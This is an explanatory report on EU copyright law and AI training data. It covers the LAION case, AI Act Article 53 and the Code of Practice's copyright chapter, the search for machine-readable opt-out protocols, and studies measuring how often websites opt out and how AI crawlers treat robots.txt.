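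Koch explained that if the directive leaves relevant questions open, his court must refer them to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A few days after the hearing, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the judges as poised to do so, possibly with questions about machine-readable opt-outs. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It could be a final judgment or a set of questions for the Court of Justice.

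The judges could also avoid deciding whether prose is machine-readable. If they agree that LAION may rely on the research exception, Kneschke loses either way. If they rule on the agency's clause but adopt the appeal court's focus on 2021, website owners will still not know whether the same words protect them now. Asking the Court of Justice what "machine-readable" means would be more useful, because its answer would apply in every member state. That would take time, and until then a developer that crawls across Europe has to allow for different answers from different courts.

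## What does the AI Act require of model providers?

To enforce her opt-out under copyright law, the photographer usually has to find out who copied her picture and then sue. The AI Act adds a duty that model providers owe even if no rightholder complains. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to "put in place a policy" to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and comply with opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*).

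The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Steptoe (2024) points out that the duty also applies to companies that trained their models outside the EU, as long as they place them on the EU market.

### A duty about policies, not single copies

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission has published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. The threshold is indicative,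 so a model below it can still qualify if it is versatile enough.

A company that sells a large image generator therefore has this duty. LAION would not have it for publishing its dataset, because a dataset is not a model. HowardsHome, the Dutch news monitor, would not have it for offering snippets of articles either. Both still had to comply with copyright law when they copied material.

A copyright claim concerns a particular copy of a work, while Article 53(1)(c) concerns the provider's general arrangements. Suppose a company has a sound system for detecting opt-outs, but a software fault lets its crawler download the harbour picture anyway. The photographer can sue over that copy, even though the company's policy may well satisfy the AI Act. If another company never checks for opt-outs but happens not to copy her picture, she has no claim against it. That company has still breached the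 AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office can act without waiting for a rightholder to sue.

A provider would hardly have "put in place" a policy that nobody follows. Peukert and Castets-Renard, the lawyers who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's copyright chapter, likewise write in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that putting a policy in place includes implementing it and assigning responsibility for it within the company.

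The Act is less clear about how good the detection has to be. The Hamburg Regional Court cited the phrase "state-of-the-art technologies" as a reason to expect developers to use AI to find opt-outs written in prose. The phrase could also mean that providers must support modern protocols. Under both readings, providers have to keep up as technology improves.

### Open weights and fine-tuned models

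Some developers publish their models' weights (the numerical parameters) under a free and open-source licence. Article 53(2) exempts them from two documentation duties, unless the model is among the most advanced, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The exemption does not cover the copyright policy. This makes sense, because published weights do not show which websites the developer crawled or whether it respected their opt-outs.

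Companies that modify an existing model have much lighter obligations. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁴. Even then, the Commission limits the company's obligations to the modification, including the new training data, so the company does not have to account for how the original developer collected its data.

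A small studio could copy ten thousand harbour pictures, including the photographer's, and fine-tune an image generator to imitate them. Under the guidelines, the studio would not need a copyright policy, because the fine-tuning would use only a tiny fraction of the original computation. Its copies could still infringe her copyright, but she would have to pursue the infringement herself. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act differently.

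### What a provider gains by signing the Code

Article 53 does not specify what a copyright policy should contain, but the Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

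Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories may demonstrate compliance with Article 53 by following it. Other providers must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. They could presumably adopt many of the same practices, but they would have to explain why these are sufficient.

The Code is meant for use until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Under Article 53(4), a provider that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. The article does not extend that presumption to providers that follow the Code.

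### The copyright chapter, measure by measure

The final chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, contains one commitment and five measures. These should be proportionate to the provider's size, with due regard for small companies and start-ups.

Measure 1.1 requires signatories to describe their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, implement it, and assign responsibility for it. It only encourages them to publish a summary, so rightholders may be unable to learn more about the policy than other measures require signatories to publish. The law firm Paul Weiss called this "a fairly loose requirement".

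Under Measure 1.2, on lawful access, signatories must not circumvent paywalls or other effective technical protection. Their crawlers must also exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The photographer's client gallery would benefit from the ban on circumvention. Excluding infringing websites would do little for her if a small blog copied her picture without permission.

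The Code's rules on opt-outs are in Measure 1.3, where signatories commit to using crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt, as specified in the existing standard. A robots.txt rule for GPTBot would thus bind OpenAI under the Code. The commitment extends to later versions only if the IETF demonstrates that AI providers and content providers can implement them.

Signatories must also comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols. A protocol can qualify if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it. It can also qualify if it is state of the art, technically implementable and "widely adopted by rightsholders", and stakeholders have generally agreed on it in an EU-facilitated process.

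The shared training token from October 2026 shows how narrow these conditions are. Under the existing robots.txt standard, the token is only the name of a crawler that does not exist. It is not a new version of the standard, and the EU process has not endorsed it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, but their support for the token is a separate promise. That could change if the IETF adopts the token. Cooper reports that the drafting of the Code helped prompt the IETF to begin its work on AI preferences.

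Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and to offer automatic notifications, such as a web feed, when this information changes. A newspaper that lists crawlers by name in robots.txt can then learn about a signatory's new crawler without searching its own server logs.

Search engine companies are encouraged to ensure that a training opt-out does not directly harm a site's indexing, but they make no firm commitment to do so. Fear of losing search traffic is one of the main reasons publishers hesitate to opt out.

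Under Measure 1.4, signatories must use proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, as happened with the song lyrics in the Munich case. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, though providers of open-source models need only warn users against such uses in the documentation. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, had sought this distinction because a free licence cannot contain such a prohibition.

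Under Measure 1.5, signatories name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightholders and their representatives, including collecting societies. The complaints must be about a failure to meet the chapter's commitments. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, an earlier draft also covered complaints about works being used in training without authorisation. The photographer can therefore complain that a signatory's crawler ignored her robots.txt file, but the measure does not require the company to deal with every claim that it trained on her picture unlawfully.

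### What changed after the third draft

The third draft came out in March 2025 and the final text four months later. The final text weakens several of the draft's commitments and strengthens others.

| Subject | Third draft | Final text | Change for rightholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later versions of robots.txt | Follow any later version of the IETF standard | Follow only versions the IETF demonstrates to be implementable | Weaker |
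| Datasets collected by others | Make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler followed robots.txt | No such commitment | Weaker |
| Search engines | Encouraged to avoid negative effects on findability | Encouraged to avoid direct adverse effects on indexing | Weaker |
| Other opt-out protocols | Make "best efforts" to identify and comply | Identify and comply, but protocols must meet more conditions | Mixed |
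| Infringing websites | Make reasonable efforts to exclude them | Exclude them | Stronger |
| Infringing output | Make reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Use safeguards against infringing reproduction, even if it happens once | Stronger |

The most serious loss for rightholders is probably the commitment on third-party datasets. Under the third draft, a developer could meet it by looking for the information on the supplier's website or asking the supplier, and did not have to check individual works. The final Code does not require even that enquiry from a signatory that obtains a web archive from a third party. The chapter only notes that copyright law still applies to such material.

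The effect depends on how the company obtains its data. If it takes LAION's list of image addresses and downloads the pictures itself, it is crawling the web, so Measure 1.3 applies. If it gets a copy of the photographer's web page from Common Crawl, which does not crawl on its behalf, the commitment to follow robots.txt does not cover that copy. So a provider can comply with the Code while using material it could not have collected with its own crawler.

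### Signing does not prove compliance with copyright law

According to the chapter's opening recital, "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Before copying anything in a member state, signatories must also check that their policy satisfies that state's copyright law. This protects rightholders from the argument that a company with the Commission's approval cannot have infringed.

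Slaughter and May made a related criticism of the "best efforts" wording in the third draft. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if a rightholder has validly opted out, however hard the developer tried to detect the opt-out. The drafters removed the wording, but a developer that follows the Code can still fall outside the exception if it misses a valid signal that the Code does not cover.

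Suppose the photographer has no robots.txt rule but writes "no text and data mining" in her site's terms. The Code does not expressly require signatories to look for opt-outs in prose, so a crawler could follow robots.txt correctly and still copy her picture. A court that follows the Hamburg Regional Court could find her opt-out valid, and the company would then need a licence even though it kept its commitment under Measure 1.3. Conversely, a signatory that fails to publish its crawler information breaks a commitment but does not infringe copyright by that failure alone.

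### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that signed the whole Code:

- **Large American providers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Other signatories:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

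xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) announced. It therefore has to demonstrate compliance with the copyright duty in another way. Meta declined to sign at all, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list, though their absence alone does not show that they refused.

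The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office supervises all GPAI providers' compliance with Article 53 of the AI Act, whether or not they have signed the Code. But a rightholder knows less about what to expect from Meta than from Google, because Meta has not promised the complaint procedure or crawler notifications in the Code. Meta could offer similar arrangements voluntarily, or defend a different policy to the Commission.

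### The search for an agreed list of protocols

Measure 1.3 leaves open which protocols count besides robots.txt. On 1 December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation to identify them, with a deadline of 9 January 2026 that it later extended to 23 January (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*, 2026).

The consultation built on a study by the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), the EU agency that registers trade marks and designs. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* dates the study to 12 May 2025 and gives its title as "The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective". From it, the Commission took seven technical solutions:

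1. TDMRep
2. C2PA's statements about data mining and AI training
3. Spawning's ai.txt
4. Spawning's "Do Not Train" registry
5. JPEG Trust, a framework for information about media files from the committee behind the JPEG image format
6. Liccium's TDM·AI
7. Open Rights Data Exchange, from the company Valunode

The questionnaire asked respondents to rate each solution they knew on whether it was mature, worked for the relevant content and at scale, could withstand tampering, and let rightholders refuse some uses and allow others. It also asked how many rightholders had adopted each solution.

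In its response to that last question, the think tank Open Future reported low uptake, which is a serious weakness. It described use of TDMRep as limited and mostly confined to news publishers close to its development. It had also seen only limited use of C2PA's opt-out statements, and it called the uptake of ai.txt very limited and sporadic. The now inactive "Do Not Train" registry had once received several million entries, while TDM·AI was not yet in use. Open Future had no experience with JPEG Trust or Open Rights Data Exchange.

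If this assessment is right, none of the five solutions Open Future knew of was clearly "widely adopted by rightsholders", as the second route in Measure 1.3 requires. The condition is reasonable for developers, because supporting a protocol that hardly anyone uses costs money and protects few works. But publishers have little reason to adopt a signal that no major developer has promised to respect. The Commission can break this deadlock only if it persuades participants to give weight to a protocol's likely uptake after they agree on it, or to its use in a particular sector.

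The Commission planned an online information session and two workshops after the survey. Participants would discuss the Commission's draft assessment at the first workshop and try to reach a general agreement at the second. The Commission would then publish a list of protocols and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

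The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026. About a week later, CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, announced in *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) that the consultation's summary report was available. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* noted "a strong disagreement between rightsholders". Stakeholders of all kinds also disagreed at the workshop, and the Commission postponed the second one, according to *Copyright & AI*, a September 2026 article on the Disruptive Competition Project, the blog of the technology industry association CCIA.

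On 19 October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs. The Commission had not published its list by early December. Signatories therefore have no agreed protocol under the second route, and robots.txt remains the only signal that Measure 1.3 names.

### What the participants want

The picture industry wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, the labels inside image files. CEPIC argues that this metadata belongs alongside the shortlisted solutions and is not a secondary or sector-specific standard. The metadata can travel with the file, and the industry has used it for more than 20 years. CEPIC also argues that supporting a system people already use would avoid delay.

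This is a good argument for including IPTC metadata in a list, especially for photographers who license their work to sites they do not control. It does not show that many of them have used the specific field for refusing data mining, because the long history of IPTC metadata is one of captions and credits. CEPIC presents IPTC as a complement to robots.txt and TDMRep, so its proposal still holds even though websites can easily remove metadata.

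CCIA wants the Commission to leave the choice to international standards bodies. In its article, CCIA argues that none of the seven solutions is fit for purpose and criticises two that it believes the Commission favours. One is TDMRep, and the other, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), adds statements by creators to C2PA records.

CCIA objects that TDMRep can conflict with robots.txt, for instance if a site reserves all mining but allows GPTBot. It also fears that developers would have to interpret legal terms in the linked policy files, which are hard to turn into instructions at the scale of the web. A list of accepted protocols should address these practical difficulties, perhaps by requiring support for the simple reservation but not for the policy files. CCIA's claim that TDMRep adds no function to robots.txt is less convincing, because a robots.txt rule for a named crawler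 leaves other companies free to copy, whereas TDMRep's number reserves rights against everyone.

CCIA objects to CAWG on grounds of identity and ownership. A C2PA record can show which camera or program produced a picture, but it does not prove who owns the copyright. Adding personal details to media files could also endanger journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents, which is why C2PA's designers left identity out. This is a strong reason not to require names in an opt-out. A label could still indicate only whether mining is allowed, although somebody could add a false one.

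The association also objects that platforms strip metadata and that a label becomes outdated when copyright changes hands. Open Future agrees that stripping limits C2PA, but considers it a valuable part of a broader set of tools. Open Future's view seems better, because losing some labels is no reason to ignore those that remain.

CCIA also complains that the Commission excluded associations representing technology companies from the workshops and that this left AI developers underrepresented. The consultation's eligibility rules admit rightholder associations but do not mention technology company associations. However, the Commission invited every signatory of the Code by default, and other GPAI providers could apply. Large developers could therefore speak for themselves, but small ones without staff for such meetings may have needed an association to represent them.

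Standards organisations took part with interests of their own. IPTC pointed out that it had created one opt-out mechanism and helped with TDMRep, C2PA and the IETF's work. In *EU Commission seeks views on protocols for TDM rights reservation expression*, STM, an association of scientific publishers, welcomed the consultation as a chance for TDMRep's "legitimisation at EU level". Slides for a November W3C meeting (W3C, 2025) went further and treated the Code as already pointing indirectly to TDMRep. The quotation in the slides leaves out the conditions on adoption and agreement, which TDMRep probably still has to meet because it is not an official standard.

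Almost everyone agrees that some standard is necessary. Even Biga, in a policy brief funded by Meta, concludes that the opt-out system needs standardised, machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for their validity. The dispute is about who should choose the standard. CCIA is right that the Code gives the Commission the role of facilitating an agreement, not imposing one. But waiting for the IETF also has drawbacks, and the large developers backed the shared training token without waiting for it.

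A published list would clarify what the AI Office expects, but it could not change the conditions for a valid opt-out. The consultation expressly left rightholders free to use any other appropriate means under Article 4(3), and the Commission told Parliament that interpreting that provision is ultimately up to the Court of Justice. A court might treat listing as good evidence that a protocol is machine-readable, but a protocol would not be invalid just because it was unlisted.

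### A registry as another way to opt out

Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, proposes a common standard and an EU registry for opt-outs, partly because developers have difficulty determining the copyright status of works and respecting rights reservations. It made the proposal in a separate consultation on copyright, which ran until 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

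The Commission has been finalising a study on whether such a registry is feasible. The registry would use digital fingerprints calculated from the works, much as TDM·AI does. The Commission describes the registry as "complementary" and wants to avoid any conflict with the Berne Convention, so it is limited in what it can require. If the photographer could opt out only by registering, protection against mining would depend on an official formality, and Bersh's objection to the current system would become much stronger.

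## Who opts out, and who sets the signal?

Lawenda measured five national webs in October 2026 and found that only a few percent of ordinary websites opt out of AI training, and that in some countries one company's software wrote most of the opt-outs. He calls a signal that a platform or hosting company sets for its users "delegated consent". Article 4 requires the reservation to come from the rightholder, so the validity of many opt-outs may depend on who wrote them.

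### Counting opt-outs in five countries

Lawenda crawled all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded, and 3,445,751 sites responded. From each site, his crawler fetched robots.txt, the home page's headers and meta tags, the TDMRep file, and two newer text files, ai.txt and llms.txt.

A site counted as opting out if it had any of the following:

- a TDMRep reservation
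- a robots.txt group that names a generative AI crawler and closes the whole site to it
- the Content Signal "ai-train=no" or a "noai" tag
- a refusal in plain language in ai.txt, llms.txt or a robots.txt comment

By this measure 45,837 sites, or 1.33%, opted out. The rate was 0.70% in Germany, 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda left out files that block every crawler without naming AI, although a court might accept such a block as a reservation. Including them would raise the national rates to between 1.19% and 4.03%.

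When the software detects an opt-out, the result is reliable. A language model labelled 300 sites without seeing the software's results, and the two agreed on 299. The checks can't rule out that the software missed up to about a quarter of opt-outs, but even then the national rates would stay below 10%.

In every country, more than 93% of opt-outs mainly took the form of crawler rules in robots.txt or Content Signals. At most 1.73% mainly used TDMRep, the protocol most closely linked to Article 4, and Lawenda found between 1 and 173 domains per country with a TDMRep file that declared an opt-out. In *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues also found that robots.txt was dominant across about four million domains and that AI-specific permission files were emerging mostly on technology sites.

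Opt-outs in terms of use are very rare, though courts have given them much attention. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites have one that mentions text and data mining or AI training. In Germany, where two thirds of sites link to a page of terms or legal notices, counting those pages would increase the number of opt-outs by only about 5%.

Many robots.txt opt-outs are also narrow. Among sites that name crawlers, between 20% in Poland and 42% in Slovakia name only one operator's crawlers. In Hungary, only 18% of them also block CCBot, so most leave their pages open to Common Crawl. Under the Amsterdam court's reasoning, these files don't reserve rights against companies whose crawlers they don't name.

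### One setting, thousands of opt-outs

Most website owners don't write their own robots.txt file. The company that hosts the site or supplies its software generates one from a template, so Lawenda could trace where the opt-outs came from. He compared each file with the templates of known vendors and checked the vendors' documentation to see whether the opt-out was on or off by default. He classed files that matched no template but were identical on at least two sites as shared, which suggests a plugin or a copied list. He treated the rest as individual files.

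Vendor defaults produced 78% of the listed Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults come from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its help pages describe separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training. Unless the owner changes them, search is allowed, AI answers are left open and training is refused, so the platform writes this line into the shop's robots.txt:

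```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Archived copies show that the line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026. The owners of those shops are very unlikely to have all changed their minds in the same few weeks.

| Vendor | Setting | Share of the vendor's sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | On by default | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On by default | 60.3% to 67.0% |
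| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off by default | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off by default | 0.19% |

The lowest figure for a default is almost thirty times the highest figure for an optional setting. The comparison is uncontrolled, because a Polish shop and a Squarespace portfolio have different owners with different interests. But those interests probably make the shop less likely to opt out, since shops usually want customers to find them by any route. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites and found that only 4.0% of the shopping sites blocked GPTBot. The Czech and Slovak opt-outs thus come largely from a kind of site that seldom opts out elsewhere.

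Without the template behind 78% of Czech opt-outs, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. By the same calculation, the Slovak rate would fall from 2.94% to 0.88%. The other three countries have rates between 0.58% and 1.68% without their own largest sources, so Czech and Slovak website owners do not appear unusually protective. This calculation assumes that none of the shops would have opted out on their own.

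Lawenda also compared the countries with a statistical model. Controlling for each site's platform shrank the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. The Czech and Slovak statutes differ on the form of an opt-out, yet the two countries look nearly alike because the same platform serves both. Five countries are too few to separate the influence of the statutes from other national differences. Poland fits the pattern less well because more of its opt-outs come from individual files and from Cloudflare's optional setting.

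Individual files made up 58% of opt-outs in Germany and 51% in Hungary, but site owners did not write all of them. In a check of such files, 43% looked software-generated. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences, such as the site's own address, individual files accounted for opt-outs on only 0.23% to 0.44% of all reachable sites. That range is the maximum share of sites with an opt-out that a person wrote for that site alone.

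### The sites that Common Crawl cannot list

Lawenda was able to measure a flaw in his five lists for one country, Slovakia, where the list from Common Crawl understates the share of domains that opt out. The Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 registered .sk domains, and he drew 10,000 of them at random. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. An estimate of the Slovak total based on that list would therefore miss about a third of the opt-outs.

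The cause is that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely enters the archive and rarely appears on a list made from it. In the random sample, 2.75% of the sites missing from the list blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of the listed sites. Opt-outs that do not mention CCBot were about equally common in both groups.

The missing sites also affect who appears to set the signal. Shoptet's line does not block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list. Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites using that file were missing. In the random sample, individual files produced 47% of the opt-outs and vendor defaults produced 30%, compared with 71% for vendor defaults on the Slovak list. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but the Czech registry does not publish its domains, so nobody can repeat the test there.

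Even a random sample misses AI crawler blocks applied in Cloudflare's network, because they leave no trace in the files that Lawenda collected. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want such a block.

### Popular sites, newspapers and start-ups

Popular websites opt out far more often than others. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6% of the million sites most visited in Google's Chrome browser fully blocked GPTBot, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. Lawenda found that in each country studied, sites on the Tranco popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites. Of the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. Popular sites are more likely to have staff who maintain opt-out files, but AI companies may also want their content more.

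News publishers opt out the most. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets blocked GPTBot. Some blocks are clearly commercial decisions. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, for instance, have licensing agreements and allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The study looked for rules against 63 AI crawlers and related names. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one of these entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot.

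This difference could affect what models learn, because developers who respect opt-outs lose more good journalism than bad. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that text from outlets with high factual standards fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of FineWeb, a training dataset made from Common Crawl, between its 2020 and 2025 releases. The rise in blocking may explain the fall, but the composition of the web also changed.

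Young software companies behave much more like ordinary websites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and could determine the crawler rules of 569. Eighteen of those (3.2%) blocked an AI training crawler. The four researchers disclose that they founded a company that sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers, which gives them a commercial reason to study whether sites welcome AI search. However, they fixed their rules for classifying blocks before they read the sampled files, and they released the results for each site.

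### Why the percentages range from 0.7% to 60%

These studies answer different questions, so their figures do not contradict each other.

| Sites examined | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| German sites listed by Common Crawl | Any opt-out signal that mentions AI or TDM | 0.70% |
| Start-ups with a clear result | Any of seven training crawlers blocked on at least one of six pages | 3.2% |
| Czech sites listed by Common Crawl | Any opt-out signal that mentions AI or TDM | 3.82% |
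| The million most visited sites | GPTBot fully blocked | 10.6% |
| The thousand most visited sites | GPTBot fully blocked | 25.2% |
| News outlets of all ratings | GPTBot blocked | 34.2% |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | Any of 63 AI names fully blocked | 60.0% |

The choice of sites explains most of the range. A list of all German domains consists mainly of small businesses, clubs and private pages, so a few hundred newspapers hardly affect its average. The definition of an opt-out matters too. A study that counted every mention of an AI crawler in robots.txt would greatly overstate how many of the start-ups opt out. Mehri and colleagues found that 17.9% of them name an AI crawler in the file, more than five times the share that block a training crawler. GPTBot appears in 98 of the files, but only 11 sites block it.

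The choice of denominator has a smaller effect. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 1,908 reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler. That is 60.0% of the 3,179 reputable sites with a valid robots.txt file, or 57.8% of all 3,299 that were online. Misinformation sites more often lack a valid file, and counting all online sites lowers their rate from 9.1% to 6.7%.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of training datasets, weighted sites by how much text they contributed. It measured the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. According to Lawenda, the audit found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. The figures are old, but the contrast still matters. If the sites with the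 most text opt out most, a developer can lose a sizeable part of its material even though almost no websites opt out.

### Whose refusal counts?

In Kneschke's case, the photo agency had published the ban on bots, so LAION argued that the reservation did not come from the rightholder. LAION cited a February 2023 email in which Kneschke wrote that he had neither the qualifications nor the money to declare a reservation himself.

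In non-binding remarks, LG Hamburg interpreted "rightholder" to include anyone who derives rights from the author. Kneschke had given the agency non-exclusive rights that it could pass on to customers, so the agency could make a reservation itself. He could probably rely on that reservation too, because in practice the agency decided who could use the picture and for what. The court also accepted a single reservation for every work on a website, because its scope is unambiguous.

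The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht likewise treated the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own. According to CMS, the court reasoned that a photographer who sells through a stock agency also agrees that the agency will market the rights on its own terms.

In *Kneschke/LAION*, Hugenholtz (2025), an emeritus professor of copyright law in Amsterdam, objects to the first court's broad notion of a rightholder. He reads the term in the directive as covering owners of copyright and related rights, not their licensees. He also thinks a licensee should not be able to opt out against the author's will, and would require the author's authorisation. For instance, an illustrator may want AI systems to be trained on her work, and a gallery that merely displays it should not be able to decide otherwise. In Kneschke's own case, the court's approach and Hugenholtz's may lead to the same result, because a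 court could find the authorisation in Kneschke's contract with the agency.

According to LexBlog, the EU's intellectual property office says in a study that an intermediary might act for a rightholder through an explicit assignment of authority, an existing arrangement to manage reproduction rights, or implied authority. A collecting society would often fit the second description, while a stock agency could arguably fit any of the three.

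A shop platform's default is a harder case, and Lawenda treats it as an open legal question. Shoptet supplies software and does not market its customers' pictures, so the appeal court's reason for attributing the agency's clause to Kneschke does not apply. The best argument for the default is implied authority. The owner has chosen the platform, can check and change the setting, and publishes the resulting file at the shop's own address. Requiring proof of a personal decision would also remove protection from the people least likely to know about robots.txt.

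The main counter-argument rests on the word "expressly". An owner who has never opened the settings page has arguably expressed nothing, and the very low uptake of optional settings suggests that most owners would not have opted out if they had to act. Many shops also show photographs supplied by manufacturers, so even a deliberate choice by the shop owner may not come from the rightholder, who could be separated from the shop by two or three contracts.

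Much should depend on what the platform tells its customers. Lawenda describes three designs: a default with a clear notice, a question at sign-up, and no default at all. An answer to the sign-up question would be the best evidence of an express decision, while a disclosed default that the owner can change supports at least an argument for implied authority. The German host PixelX serves a robots.txt containing the opt-out to every hosted site that lacks its own. This is weaker evidence of the owner's authority, because nothing in the file shows whether the owner knows about it.

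A developer could match templates as Lawenda did and disregard the opt-outs that platforms wrote. This would be riskier than respecting every opt-out, because the developer has to prove that the exception applies, and an owner who sues could produce a contract or an email that authorised the platform to opt out.

If a platform writes an opt-out, a court may have to ask whether the rightholder wanted it. But when the platform writes nothing and the rightholder has not opted out in another way, the TDM exception applies regardless of what the rightholder wanted. A vendor can therefore leave thousands of sites legally open to mining by doing nothing, but it is uncertain whether an opt-out it writes for them would be legally effective.

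### Creators who do not run the website

The Hamburg appeal ruling helps a photographer only if her agency has opted out in a valid form. The photographer with the harbour picture could ask the travel magazine to reserve TDM rights as a condition of her licence, but a freelancer seldom has the bargaining power to make a publisher change its robots.txt.

Creators with their own portfolio sites often depend on the company that hosts those sites. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed artists and examined the controls that hosting platforms offer in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. Lawenda summarises their work as showing that features such as Squarespace's blocking option matter to creators, yet only 0.19% of live Squarespace sites use it. Some owners may never have noticed the setting, and others may want AI search tools to find them. Lawenda suggests interviewing site owners on hosted platforms,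 because the files cannot show which explanation is right.

The available statistics give little information about how many creators have opted out, because researchers count websites or words, not authors. A photo agency can opt out on behalf of thousands of photographers with one robots.txt file, which researchers who count websites would record as a single opt-out.

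## Do AI crawlers and developers respect the opt-outs?

When researchers tested AI companies' bots on websites the researchers controlled, the best-known training crawlers stayed out of pages that robots.txt disallowed. Bots that fetch pages to answer a chatbot user's question comply far less reliably, and OpenAI now states that robots.txt may not apply to the ones it runs. Developers can also get training data without crawling a site themselves, by taking its pages from someone else's archive, or may have copied the pages years before the site's owner objected.

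### Training crawlers, search crawlers and fetchers

AI companies run three kinds of bot: training crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot, search crawlers such as OAI-SearchBot, and fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, which download a page when it is needed to answer a user's question. Mehri and colleagues classify other companies' bots the same way. Anthropic runs ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User as a fetcher. Perplexity's fetcher is Perplexity-User, and Meta's is Meta-ExternalFetcher.

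The distinction matters legally because an Article 4 opt-out concerns copying for TDM. If ChatGPT-User copies a newspaper's article, a court would first have to decide whether fetching a page for an answer is TDM. Szpunar treated fetching pages to ground an answer separately from training. The Code of Practice's commitment to follow robots.txt concerns crawling for data mining and model training, so a company could keep that commitment even if its fetcher ignores robots.txt.

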